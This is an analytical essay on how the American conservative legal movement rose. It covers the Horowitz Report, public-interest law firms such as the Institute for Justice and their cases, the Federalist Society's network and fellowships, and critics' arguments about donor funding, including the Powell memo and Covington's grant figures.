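Horowitz's most painful advice was to stop funding most of the existing firms. He criticized Pacific Legal and Mountain States less than the others, but still complained that they were too far from Washington. During the 1980s the foundations withdrew support from many of the older groups. One person in the movement told Southworth there was a sense of crisis because donors thought they had not gotten their money's worth.

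He also wanted new firms to depend less on business. The successful later firms did, but they still needed rich donors. Mellor and his colleague Clint Bolick founded the Institute for Justice in 1991 with $350,000 for its first year from Charles Koch, the oil and gas magnate. Koch was backing a programme they had designed, whereas the early firms' donors had often influenced which cases those firms took.

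Horowitz thought firms should specialise by issue instead of region, and the later ones mostly did. They included groups devoted to property rights, home schooling and affirmative action. By the early 2000s donors had become reluctant to pay for a broad programme, and one lawyer told Southworth that a group now needed "a pretty well-defined product to sell".

Horowitz was right that federal regulators were in Washington, but moving there had a drawback, because much of American law is state law. According to City Journal's *Unfinished Legal Business*, conservative lawyers flocked to the capital and too often left state legal systems to liberals. The Claremont Review of Books, in its review of Teles, notes that state courts took up the liberal activism that federal judges were abandoning.

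Horowitz also urged the movement to compete for law students, because students thought they had to choose between serving the public through liberal causes and selling out to a private firm. The Lever's podcast episode *Master Plan Bonus* quotes him as hoping to capture "youthful loyalties". He wanted to staff the movement's law firms with former law-review editors and judges' clerks. Two years later, the Olin Foundation helped pay for the student conference from which the Federalist Society grew, and then for a speakers' bureau and new chapters. Olin's grants to elite law schools also fitted his advice, though it had backed Manne well before he gave it.

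Horowitz argued that idealistic young lawyers would not join a movement that seemed to care only about corporations, so conservatives needed clients whom a large institution had treated unfairly. Representing them would also make liberals look like defenders of unresponsive institutions. Donors could not buy this moral appeal directly, but they could fund firms that chose their own clients.

His last piece of advice was to stop favoring results that were quick and easy to count, such as amicus briefs, over a long argument about ideas. The foundations already had some practice at this, and they now paid writers to develop legal theories and funded research to plan whole series of lawsuits. An early project at the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, consisted largely of finding three authors and letting them write.

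The report's influence is easy to overstate. Muehlhauser notes that other, lesser-known reports reached similar conclusions, and Southworth points out that the editor Irving Kristol had already been urging corporations to invest in ideas. The learning was also slow, as the two firms Teles admires most opened nine and eleven years after Horowitz finished the report.

Some of the movement's critics think the report was the master plan that Teles says did not exist. Daley (2024), in *The Other Memo That Started the Conservative Legal Movement*, argues that anyone who wants to know how the right captured the courts should start with it rather than with Powell's more famous memorandum. But by 1980 the donors had spent several years paying for firms that Horowitz thought were mostly badly designed, which is hard to reconcile with a plan laid down in 1971. The groups also fought one another. A lawyer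 told Southworth that conservatives in the 1970s were "at war with each other" until the Heritage Foundation pressed them to stop.

There was some coordination later. Southworth names Michael Joyce, then at Olin, Richard Larry at Scaife and Leslie Lenkowsky at Smith Richardson as its main architects. They knew what each other's grantees were doing, and if several foundations each gave the same group $50,000, they expected more from it. Religious donors went further in 1993, when evangelical leaders created the Alliance Defense Fund to channel money to Christian legal groups that agreed to cooperate. Teles's view seems right for the 1970s but needs qualifying for the later period, because individual groups made detailed plans and a few donors discussed with each other which groups to back.

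### Two firms and two cases

Michael McDonald and colleagues from the Washington Legal Foundation, one of the older groups, started the Center for Individual Rights in 1989. The new firm avoided business causes and insisted on running its own cases. Many conservatives then wanted judges to do less, but the center wanted them to extend existing rights to people whom liberal groups had not represented. Universities were a promising target because conservative students there could claim to be the dissenters.

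Ronald Rosenberger and some fellow students at the University of Virginia had started *Wide Awake*, a magazine with a Christian view of campus life. The university used student fees to pay outside printers for student publications, but it refused to pay this magazine's $5,862 bill because the magazine promoted religious belief. The dispute suited the center well because a public institution had treated one set of student writers differently from the rest, and the sum was too small for anyone to suspect a business interest.

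The students lost in two lower courts. The appeals court accepted that the university had discriminated against their viewpoint, but thought paying the bill would amount to government support for religion. Michael McConnell, a law professor, argued the case in the Supreme Court. He had spoken at the first Federalist Society conference in 1982, while he was a lawyer in the government's budget office, where Horowitz was general counsel. In 1995 the Court ruled 5–4 for the students, holding that once the university had decided to pay for student opinion, it could not leave out religious opinion.

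The center also lost some big cases. In 2003 it represented white applicants whom the University of Michigan had rejected. The Supreme Court struck down the undergraduate college's automatic points for minority applicants but upheld the law school's more flexible policy, and the law school ruling protected race-conscious admissions for the next twenty years.

The Institute for Justice, Mellor and Bolick's firm, planned further ahead. After Mountain States, Mellor had run the Pacific Research Institute, a think tank in San Francisco, where he commissioned books on economic liberty, property rights and free speech. The Federalist Society's *William Mellor* describes these books as the firm's litigation blueprint. Its early clients included African-American hairdressers and taxi drivers whom licensing rules had kept from working. Most people have little interest in licensing rules, but they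 can easily sympathise with a hairdresser who cannot braid hair for a living without a state licence. The firm aimed to defend ordinary Americans, "especially those of modest means", according to the Institute for Justice's *William "Chip" Mellor*.

In 2000 the firm began representing Susette Kelo and her neighbours in Fort Trumbull, a modest waterfront district of New London, Connecticut. The city wanted their land for a private development beside the drug company Pfizer's new research centre. One neighbour, Wilhelmina Dery, had lived in her house since she was born there in 1918. The Constitution lets government take property for "public use" if it pays the owner. The firm argued that handing the land to a private developer could not be a public use, even if the city hoped it would bring jobs and tax revenue. It also persuaded the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to file a brief supporting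 the owners.

A trial judge saved some of the houses, but Connecticut's highest court then ruled for the city on all of them. In June 2005 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the city, holding that economic development counted as a public use. The loss brought the firm more attention than most victories would have. Bernie Sanders, a socialist congressman, criticised the Court for failing to protect private property. More than 40 states passed laws to limit such takings, though many had large loopholes. The land in Fort Trumbull stood empty for years. Melnick concludes in the Claremont Review of Books that presenting conservatives as defenders of the little guy mattered as much to the firm as winning.

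### Spread betting and personal judgment

Teles calls the donors' method spread betting. They backed many ventures, expected a good number to fail, and moved money towards the ones that did well. If each venture has a one-in-ten chance of success, funding twenty independent ventures instead of one raises the chance of at least one success from 10 to 88 per cent. More careful planning might improve each venture's odds, but probably by much less than this.

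The method only works if the donor can recognise a success. The conservative foundations judged this by dealing closely with the people who ran the projects they funded and by asking trusted friends in the movement how things were going. They also accepted aims that were hard to measure. Teles thinks this approach suits a donor who wants to change the climate of opinion, because the most important results of that work are the hardest to measure.

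The history of the law firms supports him on this point. A foundation that judged the early firms by the number of briefs they filed would have thought them a success, and one that judged the Institute for Justice by its Supreme Court victories would have marked *Kelo* as a failure. Horowitz instead asked who worked at the firms, who paid them and whether anyone at the law schools respected them, and he reached conclusions that the donors could act on before the courts had ruled.

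Teles adds that the new ideas came mostly from new organisations, and that existing ones changed much later, if at all. Pacific Legal is an exception. Mountain States fits the pattern better, since it now looks for individual clients with sympathetic stories, much as the Institute for Justice does. Teles also warns other movements against copying the conservatives' organisations, because these were designed to address the particular weaknesses of conservatives at the time. Still, people did learn from Mellor directly. Mark Chenoweth of the New Civil Liberties Alliance, which litigated a companion case to *Loper Bright*, recalls that after joining the group at its founding he rang Mellor first, according to the Institute for Justice (2025). He was accepting a prize in Mellor's name, so his account is probably somewhat generous.

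### Only the survivors?

Southworth names about thirty conservative legal groups or programmes that opened in the 1980s and 1990s, and Teles's argument for learning rests mainly on two of them. Those two successes would be much weaker evidence if the other groups had followed the same advice and achieved little. Nobody seems to have compared the groups that took Horowitz's advice with those that ignored it. The Center for Individual Rights, one of the two successes, did not adopt its rival's search for sympathetic clients and press coverage, so it is hard to say which part of the advice mattered.

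The courts had also changed. The early firms brought their first cases before Reagan had appointed any judges, while both later firms opened after he had left office. A good argument from the Center for Individual Rights might have lost in 1978, and some of the early firms' weak arguments might have done better in 1995.

Many founders of the newer groups had come from the older ones and competed with them for money, so they had reason to tell Southworth that the older firms were badly run. The Washington Examiner's *Justice for All?* says Teles had free access to the Olin Foundation's archives, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *Steven Teles, The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* reports that the people in the book uniformly praise its accuracy. This suggests that he got the facts right, but it may also mean that he accepted the donors' flattering picture of themselves as people who faced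 their mistakes honestly. Muehlhauser's support adds little, since he spent less than ten hours on this case and relied mostly on Teles.

It's also hard for another funder to tell whether these donors had good judgment or good luck. If thirty donors with no judgment each backed ten ventures, and each venture had a one-in-ten chance of success, on average two of the donors would have three or more successes, and historians would probably write about those two. Ruling out luck would require a record of what the donors expected before the results came in. A funder today could keep such a record and pay for a critic as blunt as Horowitz, but it could not easily copy the friendships through which Joyce and Larry learned whom to trust.

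Teles also neglects social conservatives. Somin (2009), in *Lessons from the Rise of Legal Conservatism*, calls this perhaps the book's most important shortcoming. Teles writes mostly about libertarians, who want judges to limit what the government does, whereas opponents of abortion and pornography wanted judges to let the government ban both. The campaign against *Roe*, which won the movement's most famous victory, belongs to this neglected half, so it was not among the cases on which Teles based his lessons.

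Somin, a law professor at George Mason, also thinks pro-market lawyers failed to follow up on their victories. A Supreme Court ruling changes little if nobody enforces it. After *Nollan*, an agency could still demand something similar from the next homeowner and hope he would not sue. Each new dispute would also raise questions the Court had not answered. Liberal groups were better at bringing the many smaller cases that turn a ruling into everyday practice.

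In his review of *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement*, Somin discloses that he belongs to the Federalist Society and clerked for the Institute for Justice as a student, so this criticism comes from a sympathizer. The donors' methods may be partly to blame. A property-rights lawyer told Southworth that the groups all wanted "the biggest cases, the most important cases". Donors who judged lawyers by their reputation within the movement would have encouraged this, because a famous Supreme Court case does far more for a lawyer's reputation than another lawsuit over a building permit.

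## The network account: what the Federalist Society did for its members

The conservative law firms needed lawyers, scholars to supply arguments, and judges who would take those arguments seriously. Somin thinks the most important finding in Teles's book is that voters' support is not enough to change the law, because somebody has to train the advocates and judges who can change it. On the network account, the Federalist Society did more to produce these people than any course or lawsuit. Ed Whelan, a conservative lawyer who writes the newsletter Confirmation Tales, calls it "far and away the organization most responsible" for the movement's rise. Whelan is hardly neutral, having spoken at more than 200 of its events. But Amanda Hollis-Brusky, a political scientist at Pomona College who worries about where the Society has taken the courts, also considers it central to the movement's rise.

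### Founding, money and growth

Steven Calabresi at Yale and Lee Liberman Otis and David McIntosh at Chicago founded the Society in 1982, while they were law students. Antonin Scalia, then a Chicago professor, helped connect the two groups and hosted the Harvard members at his home. In April the students held a conference at Yale, with Robert Bork as the main speaker. Stephen Breyer, later one of the Supreme Court's liberals, had agreed to speak but cancelled after a death in his family. Teles, quoted in Deseret News (2025), calls the event "intellectually ambitious but organizationally modest". The organisers wanted to begin a response to the legal profession's liberal orthodoxy and had no plan for a permanent institution.

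The Society's founders raised money through personal contacts. Cady recounts that Spencer Abraham, who edited a conservative law journal at Harvard, knew Irving Kristol's son William and through such connections reached Michael Joyce at the Olin Foundation. Olin gave the journal $6,000 and helped pay the fares of about seventy students who came to Yale from other schools. By October 1983 the Society had raised $103,000, more than half of it from Olin and the Institute for Educational Affairs, another conservative grant-maker.

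Over two decades Olin gave the Society more than $5.5 million, or about $275,000 a year. That is less than a third of what it gave Harvard's law and economics center. Eugene Meyer, the Society's president, has said that without Olin it "might not exist at all", though a grateful recipient would probably say so whether or not it was true. The Society also collected dues, and Heilbrunn mentions substantial in-kind contributions, so it had more resources than the grants alone.

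Membership rose sharply after the Senate rejected Bork's nomination to the Supreme Court in 1987. *Understanding Federalist Society Network Influence* (Hollis-Brusky, 2015) reports more than 40,000 members. About 10,000 were students in 200 campus chapters, and the rest belonged to a lawyers' division with chapters in 75 cities and 15 groups for particular fields of law. The student chapters held about 1,000 events a year, which drew nearly 48,000 students.

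### The rule against taking positions

The Federalist Society attaches a notice to its speakers' biographies saying that it takes no position on particular legal or policy questions. It doesn't lobby, endorse candidates or file amicus briefs, though its members do all of these things independently. Teles calls the policy "boundary maintenance" and traces it to an early decision by the Society's leaders to help members with their own activism instead of trying to influence the government directly.

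The rule allowed people who disagreed to stay in the same organisation. A libertarian and a Catholic conservative might quarrel over pornography laws, but they could run a chapter together because the chapter never had to vote on them. In a reply to his critics that Somin posted, Teles wrote that none of the founders was a religious conservative, but all of them wanted an organisation that religious conservatives could join. Orin Kerr, a law professor, agrees in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Thoughts on Steven M. Teles* that this openness explains much of the Society's influence. The conservative lawyers interviewed for The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Networks* were less sure, and thought the Society reached some parts of the coalition more deeply than others.

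Judges benefited too. Whelan objects to judges being active in the American Bar Association because it files briefs in their courts, sometimes on contentious subjects such as abortion. The Federalist Society doesn't file briefs, so a judge could attend its dinners without that conflict. The Society also preferred debates to lectures, and it often invited liberals. Teles thinks this attracted outsiders and kept the members' ideas from going stale.

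Heilbrunn doubts that anyone can separate the Society from its members as neatly as Teles does, and some evidence supports him. By Teles's own account, the Society set out after Bork's defeat to "get revenge on the liberal legal elites", chiefly by attacking the bar association's standing. The Society also took a position in its founding statement, that "the state exists to preserve freedom". Calabresi told Hollis-Brusky that he wanted a network of alumni "who have been shaped in a particular way", and that those who entered government had tended to push policy in a libertarian or conservative direction. The rule against taking positions did restrain what the Society formally did, at least until its leaders' part in choosing presidents' judicial nominees stretched it, but it never committed the Society to being neutral about results.

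### One member's career

Teles finds that the Society recruited its members, trained them, made their opinions respectable and gave them connections. Suppose a student called Claire enters a leading law school in 1995 with a vague sense that her professors are too quick to favour government regulation.

She first comes across the Society when its chapter holds a debate between a visiting libertarian and one of her own teachers. The visitor does well and lunch is free, so she returns. According to PJ Media's *How Conservatives Won the Law* (2018), Teles says many early members had once been liberals and hoped to draw others in the same way, by showing how serious the conservative case was. Some newcomers have more practical motives. In *How the Federalist Society Conquered the American Legal System* (Shamshiri, Hamam and Liroff, 2024), Hollis-Brusky says she often hears of students who are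 unsure whether they are conservative but decide to hedge their bets because they see that the Society has the best speakers and dinners.

In her second year Claire becomes president of the chapter. She invites speakers, chairs debates and has to defend her opinions against classmates who come to attack them. Teles argues that repeated contact with other conservatives turned general attitudes into "well-formed philosophical commitments" and made members more willing to defend them in public. Law schools also provide this kind of training, but few then offered much of it to conservatives.

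Respectability is a less visible benefit, but it may have mattered most for the law itself. Jack Balkin, a liberal law professor at Yale, has written that an argument moves from "positively loony" to "positively thinkable" faster when powerful people make it. Claire hears a federal judge defend a reading of the Constitution that her professor dismissed in a sentence. When she later uses the judge's argument in a brief, the court is less likely to see her as a crank.

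The Society also gave its members connections. A judge who had spoken to a student's chapter could hire her as a clerk, and when a Republican won the White House, the people filling posts at the Justice Department might know her name. Reagan's administration and the judges he appointed had hired all of the Society's founders, which showed ambitious young lawyers that a clear ideological record could now help them. An official in George W. Bush's administration told Teles that membership was "a costly signal of commitment to legal conservatism", because law schools were so liberal. The official and his colleagues also checked whether a candidate came to the monthly lunches or to the annual barbecue given by Ted Olson, a prominent conservative lawyer. Heilbrunn asks how attending a barbecue ever hurt anyone, which is a fair question about lawyers in Washington, but it is more plausible that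 membership could hurt a student who needed references from liberal professors.

Some years later a president makes Claire a judge. She has life tenure, so nobody can offer her much or punish her, but she still cares what people she respects think of her. Conservatives had long complained that Republican appointees such as Harry Blackmun and David Souter moved left to win the approval of Washington's liberal press and hostesses. They called this the Greenhouse effect, after Linda Greenhouse, the New York Times's Supreme Court reporter. The Society gave conservative judges a different audience, with its own dinners, conferences and critics. Calabresi told Hollis-Brusky that criticism from conservative lawyers "absolutely" helps keep the justices in check. His remark is good evidence of what the founders hoped for, but the voting records of recent appointees are a better test of whether it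 happened.

### Why debate produced connections

Teles argues that members came for the legal debate, and that friendships, references and job offers followed as a by-product. He doubts that an organisation set up to provide them directly would have succeeded.

Judges could learn something from seeing the Federalist Society on a student's CV because the Society did not advertise itself as a route to good jobs. If it had, it would have filled up with people who wanted them. An evening on the separation of powers is dull for anyone who doesn't care about the subject, so the students who kept coming were mostly sincere. Debates also let visiting judges hear students think aloud, which drinks receptions rarely do. If the Society had recommended people for posts, it would have had to choose between libertarians and religious conservatives, who would soon have fought over its leadership.

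The word "by-product" is somewhat misleading, however, because the founders wanted a network from the start. Thomas Smith, a law professor and former member, told Hollis-Brusky that in the Society's early days they were already talking about the need to "credential young conservatives" and create a rival elite. Teles may still be right that they could build the network only by giving people another reason to meet.

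His argument also implies that the Society should gradually become less useful to employers as it succeeds. Once everybody knows that membership leads to clerkships, careerists will attend the evenings on the separation of powers too. The Bush officials may have already met this problem, since they counted lunches as well as looking for the Society's name on a CV.

### From judicial restraint to original meaning

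Many early members said they believed in judicial restraint, the idea that unelected judges should leave policy to elected legislators. Charles Cooper, who worked in Reagan's Justice Department, told Hollis-Brusky that the Society's "belief in a restrained judiciary" had attracted him. He also said that judges should read the Constitution as its authors intended. The two ideas seemed compatible at first, because conservatives mainly wanted judges to stop inventing rights.

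Judicial restraint and originalism can conflict, though. Suppose a city bans handguns. A judge who believes in restraint will probably uphold the ban, since elected councillors passed it and the Second Amendment's wording is unclear. An originalist judge asks what the amendment meant when the country adopted it in 1791. If it gave each citizen a right to own a gun, she must strike the ban down whatever the voters want. The Supreme Court struck down Washington's handgun ban on this reasoning in *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), by five votes to four.

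Debate also changed originalism. Justice William Brennan, a liberal, called the search for the founders' intentions "arrogance cloaked as humility", because nobody could know what they were. Dozens of men drafted the Constitution and many more voted to ratify it, and their intentions differed. From the mid-1980s, Scalia and others responded by looking instead for what an informed reader of the time would have taken the words to mean. Dictionaries, newspapers and the ratification debates offer some evidence of that meaning, although historians still dispute it.

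Meyer concedes that the Society did not invent any of this, but he thinks the debate would not have got so far without it. The Society devoted two national conferences to originalism and ran an online series that usually set an originalist against a critic. When Hollis-Brusky asked just over 40 leading figures what united the members, originalism received 31 mentions, more than any other principle.

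Hollis-Brusky suspects that convenience played a part. She argues that a network of lawyers can adjust its beliefs to suit its aims because experiments can't refute a reading of the Constitution the way they can refute a scientific theory. Judicial restraint suited conservatives while liberals held most judgeships, and it became less attractive as conservatives took over. The timing fits her explanation at least as well as it fits Meyer's.

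Teles offers another explanation for some of the change. In the reply that Somin posted, he recalls that the Center for Individual Rights, one of the successful later law firms, began with projects to strengthen school principals and housing authorities and to make libel suits easier to win. Earlier rulings gave it little support for these projects, so it turned to free speech, where precedents were strong and it could use them against liberal universities. On this view, some lawyers became more libertarian because libertarian arguments were the ones courts would accept. Debate inside the Society can hardly account for that shift, though it may explain why members already had the arguments ready.

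### Tracing ideas into Supreme Court opinions

In her book on the Society, Hollis-Brusky goes beyond interviews and borrows the idea of an "epistemic community" from the study of international relations. The term describes a group of experts who share beliefs and guide officials through decisions too technical for them to make alone. Scientists who advise governments on a pollution treaty are an example. She calls the Society's version a "political epistemic network" because a constitutional lawyer's authority depends less on proof than on the position she holds. If such a network loses an argument, it can keep making it until its own members become judges.

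She took the names of 1,190 speakers from the programs of the Society's national conferences from 1982 to 2012. Academics made up 37 per cent and federal judges 13 per cent. She removed the liberal guests, such as Laurence Tribe of Harvard, then used speeches, newsletters and articles to work out what the remaining speakers believed about gun rights, free speech and the limits of federal power. Next she took the main Supreme Court rulings in each field and recorded every speaker who had taken part in them, whether as a justice, clerk, lower-court judge, litigator or author of an amicus brief. Finally, she coded the briefs and opinions for references to the network's scholarship and to the historical sources that originalists rely on.

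Her earlier study, *It's the Network* (2013), applied the approach to 12 cases on federalism and the separation of powers from 1983 to 2001. The network's ideas spread most successfully into opinions that moved furthest from the Court's previous rulings. This makes sense because justices have to publish reasons for their decisions, and those who abandon precedent need history and arguments to replace it. The Society's members had been preparing both for years.

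In her account, the network's influence varied by issue. On guns, she says, it followed a popular movement and supplied legal language for what many people already believed. It led on campaign spending, where both parties had broadly accepted limits until its lawyers built a case against them. If she is right, campaign spending is the better example of a network changing the law.

Hollis-Brusky's method can't show how much would have happened without the Society. She chose fields in which the law had already moved to the right, so her cases are little evidence of how often the network tried and failed. A justice may also quote James Madison without any help from the Society. She acknowledges some of these limits. She says her list of speakers covers less than 3 per cent of the membership, and that by influence she means shaping the content and direction of rulings, not changing votes.

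### The Olin Fellows

The Society also ran a fellowship program whose results are fairly easy to count. In 1996 James Piereson of the Olin Foundation asked Meyer how they might alter the balance of opinion in law schools. Law and economics had given conservatives a way into the schools, but Piereson thought that a dean offered money for conservative constitutional law would "reject the idea out of hand". Gary Lawson of Boston University told Meyer how much a year as a research fellow had helped him to find a teaching post. Candidates for such posts needed published articles, which few practising lawyers had time to write. David Bernstein, another law professor, recalls independently suggesting a fellowship program.

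The Olin Fellowships began in 1997. Fellows received a desk at a good law school, a year to write without teaching duties, and introductions to scholars who could act as referees. By 2016 the fellowship paid $60,000 and provided health insurance. Cady's study, which appeared in the journal that Abraham had once edited, follows the 50 people who held the fellowships from 1997 to 2011. Two taught abroad, and 32 of the other 48 had found permanent or tenure-track posts at American law schools. By comparison, about 12 per cent of all applicants for such posts succeeded between 1991 and 2007.

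That comparison makes the program look more effective than it was. Twelve of the 50 had clerked at the Supreme Court, and 34 had degrees from Harvard, Yale, Columbia, Michigan or Chicago. Teles thought it would be surprising if people with these credentials did not find teaching jobs. The fellows Cady interviewed all gave the fellowship some credit, and one called it a "but-for cause" of his post. A fairer test would compare fellows with the applicants the Society narrowly turned down, but Cady did not have that information.

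The results were weakest where the Society most wanted them. Of the 13 fellows who worked mainly in law and economics, 11 found posts, compared with about six in ten of the others. Only 14 of the 32 professors taught public law, which includes constitutional law. Six taught at the country's 14 highest-ranked schools (Cady's text says five, but she lists six). Students told Cady they could barely detect their professors' politics in class, and one untenured professor admitted to keeping a low profile for fear of bad evaluations.

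Cady's measure also misses careers outside academia. Steven Menashi appears in her table without a teaching post, but he became a federal appeals judge in 2019. Amy Coney Barrett, a fellow in 2001, counts as a success because Notre Dame hired her, but her seat on the Supreme Court matters far more to the movement. Neither career proves that the fellowship made the difference, but a funder judging the program only by faculty appointments would have undervalued it.

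### The liberal imitator

Liberals launched their own version, the American Constitution Society, in July 2001. It grew out of a group at Georgetown's law school, and Janet Reno, Bill Clinton's attorney general, spoke at the launch. The Nation's *The Liberal Riposte* presents it as an attempt to counter the Federalist Society. Two years later Jamin Raskin, a liberal law professor, told Fox News that "the conservatives have been shrewder in organizing". The American Constitution Society now has more than 250 student and lawyer chapters, according to Georgetown Law, close to the 275 that Hollis-Brusky counted for the Federalist Society.

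The American Constitution Society does not seem to have caught up with the Federalist Society in influence. Adam Chilton, a law professor at Chicago, reports in *The Market for FedSoc* that liberal students commonly complain that joining does not even get them a good set of course notes, let alone a clerkship. One obvious difference is that the Federalist Society takes no official policy positions, while the American Constitution Society says its mission is to "support and advocate for" progressive laws. Chilton lists other common explanations: the Federalist Society is older, appeals more to rich donors and can unite around originalism.

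Chilton thinks all of these miss the point, which is that 75 to 85 per cent of elite lawyers are liberal. If 800 of 1,000 candidates for clerkships are liberal and 200 are conservative, a conservative judge who ignores politics will hire a liberal four times out of five. But if half the conservatives spend years in the Federalist Society, and 2 per cent of the liberals do the same to deceive employers, the Society will contain 100 of the conservatives and 16 of the liberals. A judge who hires from it will then get a conservative 86 per cent of the time.

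A liberal judge would gain much less from an equivalent liberal society. Picking blindly, she already finds a liberal 80 per cent of the time, and avoiding Federalist Society members raises this to 89 per cent. The 2 per cent figure is only a guess, but the contrast would hold across a fairly wide range of values. Hollis-Brusky adds that liberal students already have many professors and networks to help them, so a new society had no unmet need to serve.

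This explains well why the Society helps conservatives find jobs, but it explains less of the Society's other work. Liberals might still gain from a place to argue out a shared theory of the Constitution, which Hollis-Brusky thinks they lack. The historian Rick Perlstein took nearly the opposite view in the seminar on Teles's book that Farrell introduced. He thought progressives had, if anything, too many ideas, and would do better to win voters with benefits such as free health care.

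Teles's warning against copying the movement's organisations therefore seems right in this case. Conservatives were few, scattered and hard for sympathetic employers to identify. The Federalist Society solved that problem, which liberals mostly did not have. Comparing the Society with the liberal group doesn't show whether the rule against taking positions was essential, because the groups' circumstances also differed. A better test would be a conservative lawyers' group of the same age that openly campaigned.

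## The critics' account: wealthy donors paid for ideas that served them

Critics think the movement succeeded mostly because its ideas served rich donors, an explanation its supporters rarely consider. Limits on regulation, lawsuits and taxes are worth a great deal to large companies and the families who own them. Some of those families funded a fairly small set of organisations for decades. Their foundations worked together, so that professors, law firms and think tanks reinforced one another. Politicians and judges then took up ideas that few voters had asked for.

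The critics could be right even if every scholar is sincere. Suppose ten young law professors sincerely hold ten different theories of negligence, and one of the theories would save chemical companies money. The companies' owners pay for that professor to run a center, hold conferences and support students. Thirty years later his students teach at good law schools, while the other nine theories survive mainly in old journals. The owners' funding determined which theory prospered, though nobody changed his mind for money. Olin's habit of leaving its scholars alone therefore does little to answer the critics.

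### The Powell memorandum

The most famous piece of evidence is *The Powell Memorandum* (Powell, 1971), which Lewis Powell wrote in August 1971 for Eugene Sydnor, chair of the US Chamber of Commerce's education committee. Sydnor had asked for something to discuss the next day. Powell advised the Chamber to keep a group of friendly scholars on call, monitor the media and build legal organisations that could fight back in court. The newspaper columnist Jack Anderson got hold of the memo in September 1972 and attacked it. The Chamber then published the whole text in its newsletter, according to the Washington and Lee University archive of the memo.

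The Nation (2024) calls the memo "the Project 2025 of the Nixon era", comparing it to the Heritage Foundation's plan for a second Trump administration. Some conservatives admire it. The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute (2024), for example, wants today's business advocates to take the battle of ideas as seriously as Powell did.

Mark Schmitt, a former policy director at George Soros's Open Society Institute, found little sign of the memo's influence. In *The Legend of the Powell Memo* (The American Prospect, 2005), he notes that most histories of the right give it no importance and that a biography of Powell leaves it out. Powell wanted the Chamber itself to do most of the work, which never happened. One story is that the memo persuaded the brewer Joseph Coors to fund the Heritage Foundation, but Coors had apparently already committed his money. Powell was a moderate Democrat,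 and Schmitt reads his memo as a call for the establishment to defend itself against the New Left. It does not attack Franklin Roosevelt or even Lyndon Johnson.

Schmitt accepts one link, between the memo and the Pacific Legal Foundation. In 1993 the Alliance for Justice, a liberal association of legal groups, traced how the memo circulated within the Chamber, how the California Chamber then proposed a nonprofit law firm, and how the foundation opened in 1973. The memo was probably only one cause, since the Reagan aides who started the firm had their own reasons to want it. Daley thinks the Horowitz Report mattered more for the courts but credits Powell with inspiring Charles and David Koch.

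The memo's best-documented effect may have been on liberals. In the early 2000s Rob Stein, a former Clinton official, put it into a slide show for wealthy liberal donors. The presentation inspired the Democracy Alliance, which became an important funder of liberal organisations, according to Schmitt's *The Myth of the Powell Memo* (Washington Monthly, 2016). He suspects the memo appealed to these donors because it made the right's success look like something they could copy by writing their own plan.

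### What Covington counted

Grant records give the critics better evidence. Sally Covington's *Moving a Public Policy Agenda* (1997), written for the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy, examined the annual reports and tax returns of 12 conservative foundations for 1992 to 1994. The foundations included Olin, Bradley, two Scaife foundations and three connected with the Koch family. Covington identified about 2,400 conservative grants worth $210 million, out of $300 million they gave in total.

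Law received $27 million of this, or about an eighth. Law schools and their law and economics programs got $16.5 million, and law firms and other legal groups got $10.5 million. Among the legal groups, the Institute for Justice received the most, $2.4 million, and the Federalist Society received $1.6 million.

Covington also found that the top 50 of the 576 recipients received 58 per cent of the foundations' money. The legal groups could spend 62 per cent of their grant money on whatever they needed, including rent and salaries, while only 18 per cent of giving by all American foundations was unrestricted in this way. This flexibility matters a good deal to a law firm, because a lawsuit can last for years and develop in ways no one could have predicted when applying for the grant.

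Her claims about influence are mostly inference. She shows that the foundations supported writers who attacked welfare and think tanks that promoted tax cuts, and that Congress later cut both welfare and taxes, but not that Congress would have done otherwise without them. Her chapter on results covers budgets, welfare and privatisation and has almost nothing on court rulings, so although she established where the money for the legal movement went, she hardly tried to show what it achieved.

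### Whose interests?

In *Dark Money* (2016), a history of the Koch, Scaife, Olin and Bradley fortunes and the politics they paid for, the New Yorker reporter Jane Mayer suggests that the donors gave because of their companies' troubles with regulators. John Olin's company had made the pesticide DDT in Alabama and polluted a river in Virginia with mercury, and it was facing new environmental rules at about the time he decided to defend free enterprise. Mayer documents the pollution well, but the motive is her inference. The foundation's admirers attribute his decision to the unrest at Cornell, which happened in the same few years. The timing fits both explanations, and Olin may well have had both reasons.

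The later grants do not fit a narrow version of the argument, in which donors bought relief for their own companies. Olin died in 1982, before his foundation began its main push into the elite law schools. Bradley moved heavily into public affairs only after Rockwell had bought the family company. Business donors with their own cases to win had the most direct interest, and they did the most harm to the first conservative law firms.

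A broader version of the critics' argument is harder to dismiss. People with large fortunes gain from low taxes and light regulation, whatever business made the money. Olin's staff openly expected economics to lead people toward free markets. In 1999 James Piereson told the political scientist Andrew Rich that the foundation was "introducing market-oriented thinking into law schools" (interview printed in Rich's *War of Ideas*, 2005). But the Ford and Rockefeller fortunes also came from big business, and by the 1960s their foundations were funding liberal causes. Wealth alone evidently doesn't determine what a foundation will support. It also matters who runs the foundation after the founder is gone, which is why John Olin wanted his to close.

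The critics' explanation fits the movement's victories in economic law much better than its most famous ones. Businesses gained from narrower antitrust law and stronger property rights, but they had much less to gain from the end of *Roe*. Big business largely opposed the movement on race-conscious admissions. When the University of Michigan's policies reached the Supreme Court in 2003, General Motors and dozens of other large companies filed briefs supporting the university. Conservatives also spent years trying to overturn the rule that courts should defer to federal agencies, which is usually named after *Chevron v. NRDC* (1984), a case that an oil company won.

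### Which side spent more?

Many critics assume that conservatives simply outspent their opponents. The figures differ widely, depending on who is counted as a liberal.

| Source and year | Conservative | Liberal or mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Covington, 1992–94, yearly grants | $70 million from 12 foundations | About $110 million from all US foundations to progressive social movements (estimate) |
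| Covington, 1995, think-tank and advocacy budgets | $77 million for five groups | $18.6 million for eight groups |
| Rich, 1996, think-tank spending | $156 million | $48 million for liberal ones; $319 million for those with no clear ideology |
| Rich, 2002, grants to policy institutes | $29 million from 12 foundations | $38 million from 12 progressive foundations; $39 million from Ford alone |

Conservative think tanks had far more money than openly liberal ones. But liberal and mainstream foundations gave more to policy work than conservative foundations did, and Ford alone gave more than all 12 of the conservative foundations that Rich examined combined. Much of the money from liberal and mainstream foundations went to places such as the Brookings Institution, which see themselves as neutral. Which side had more money therefore depends on whether places like Brookings, which has hired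 Republicans, count as liberal.

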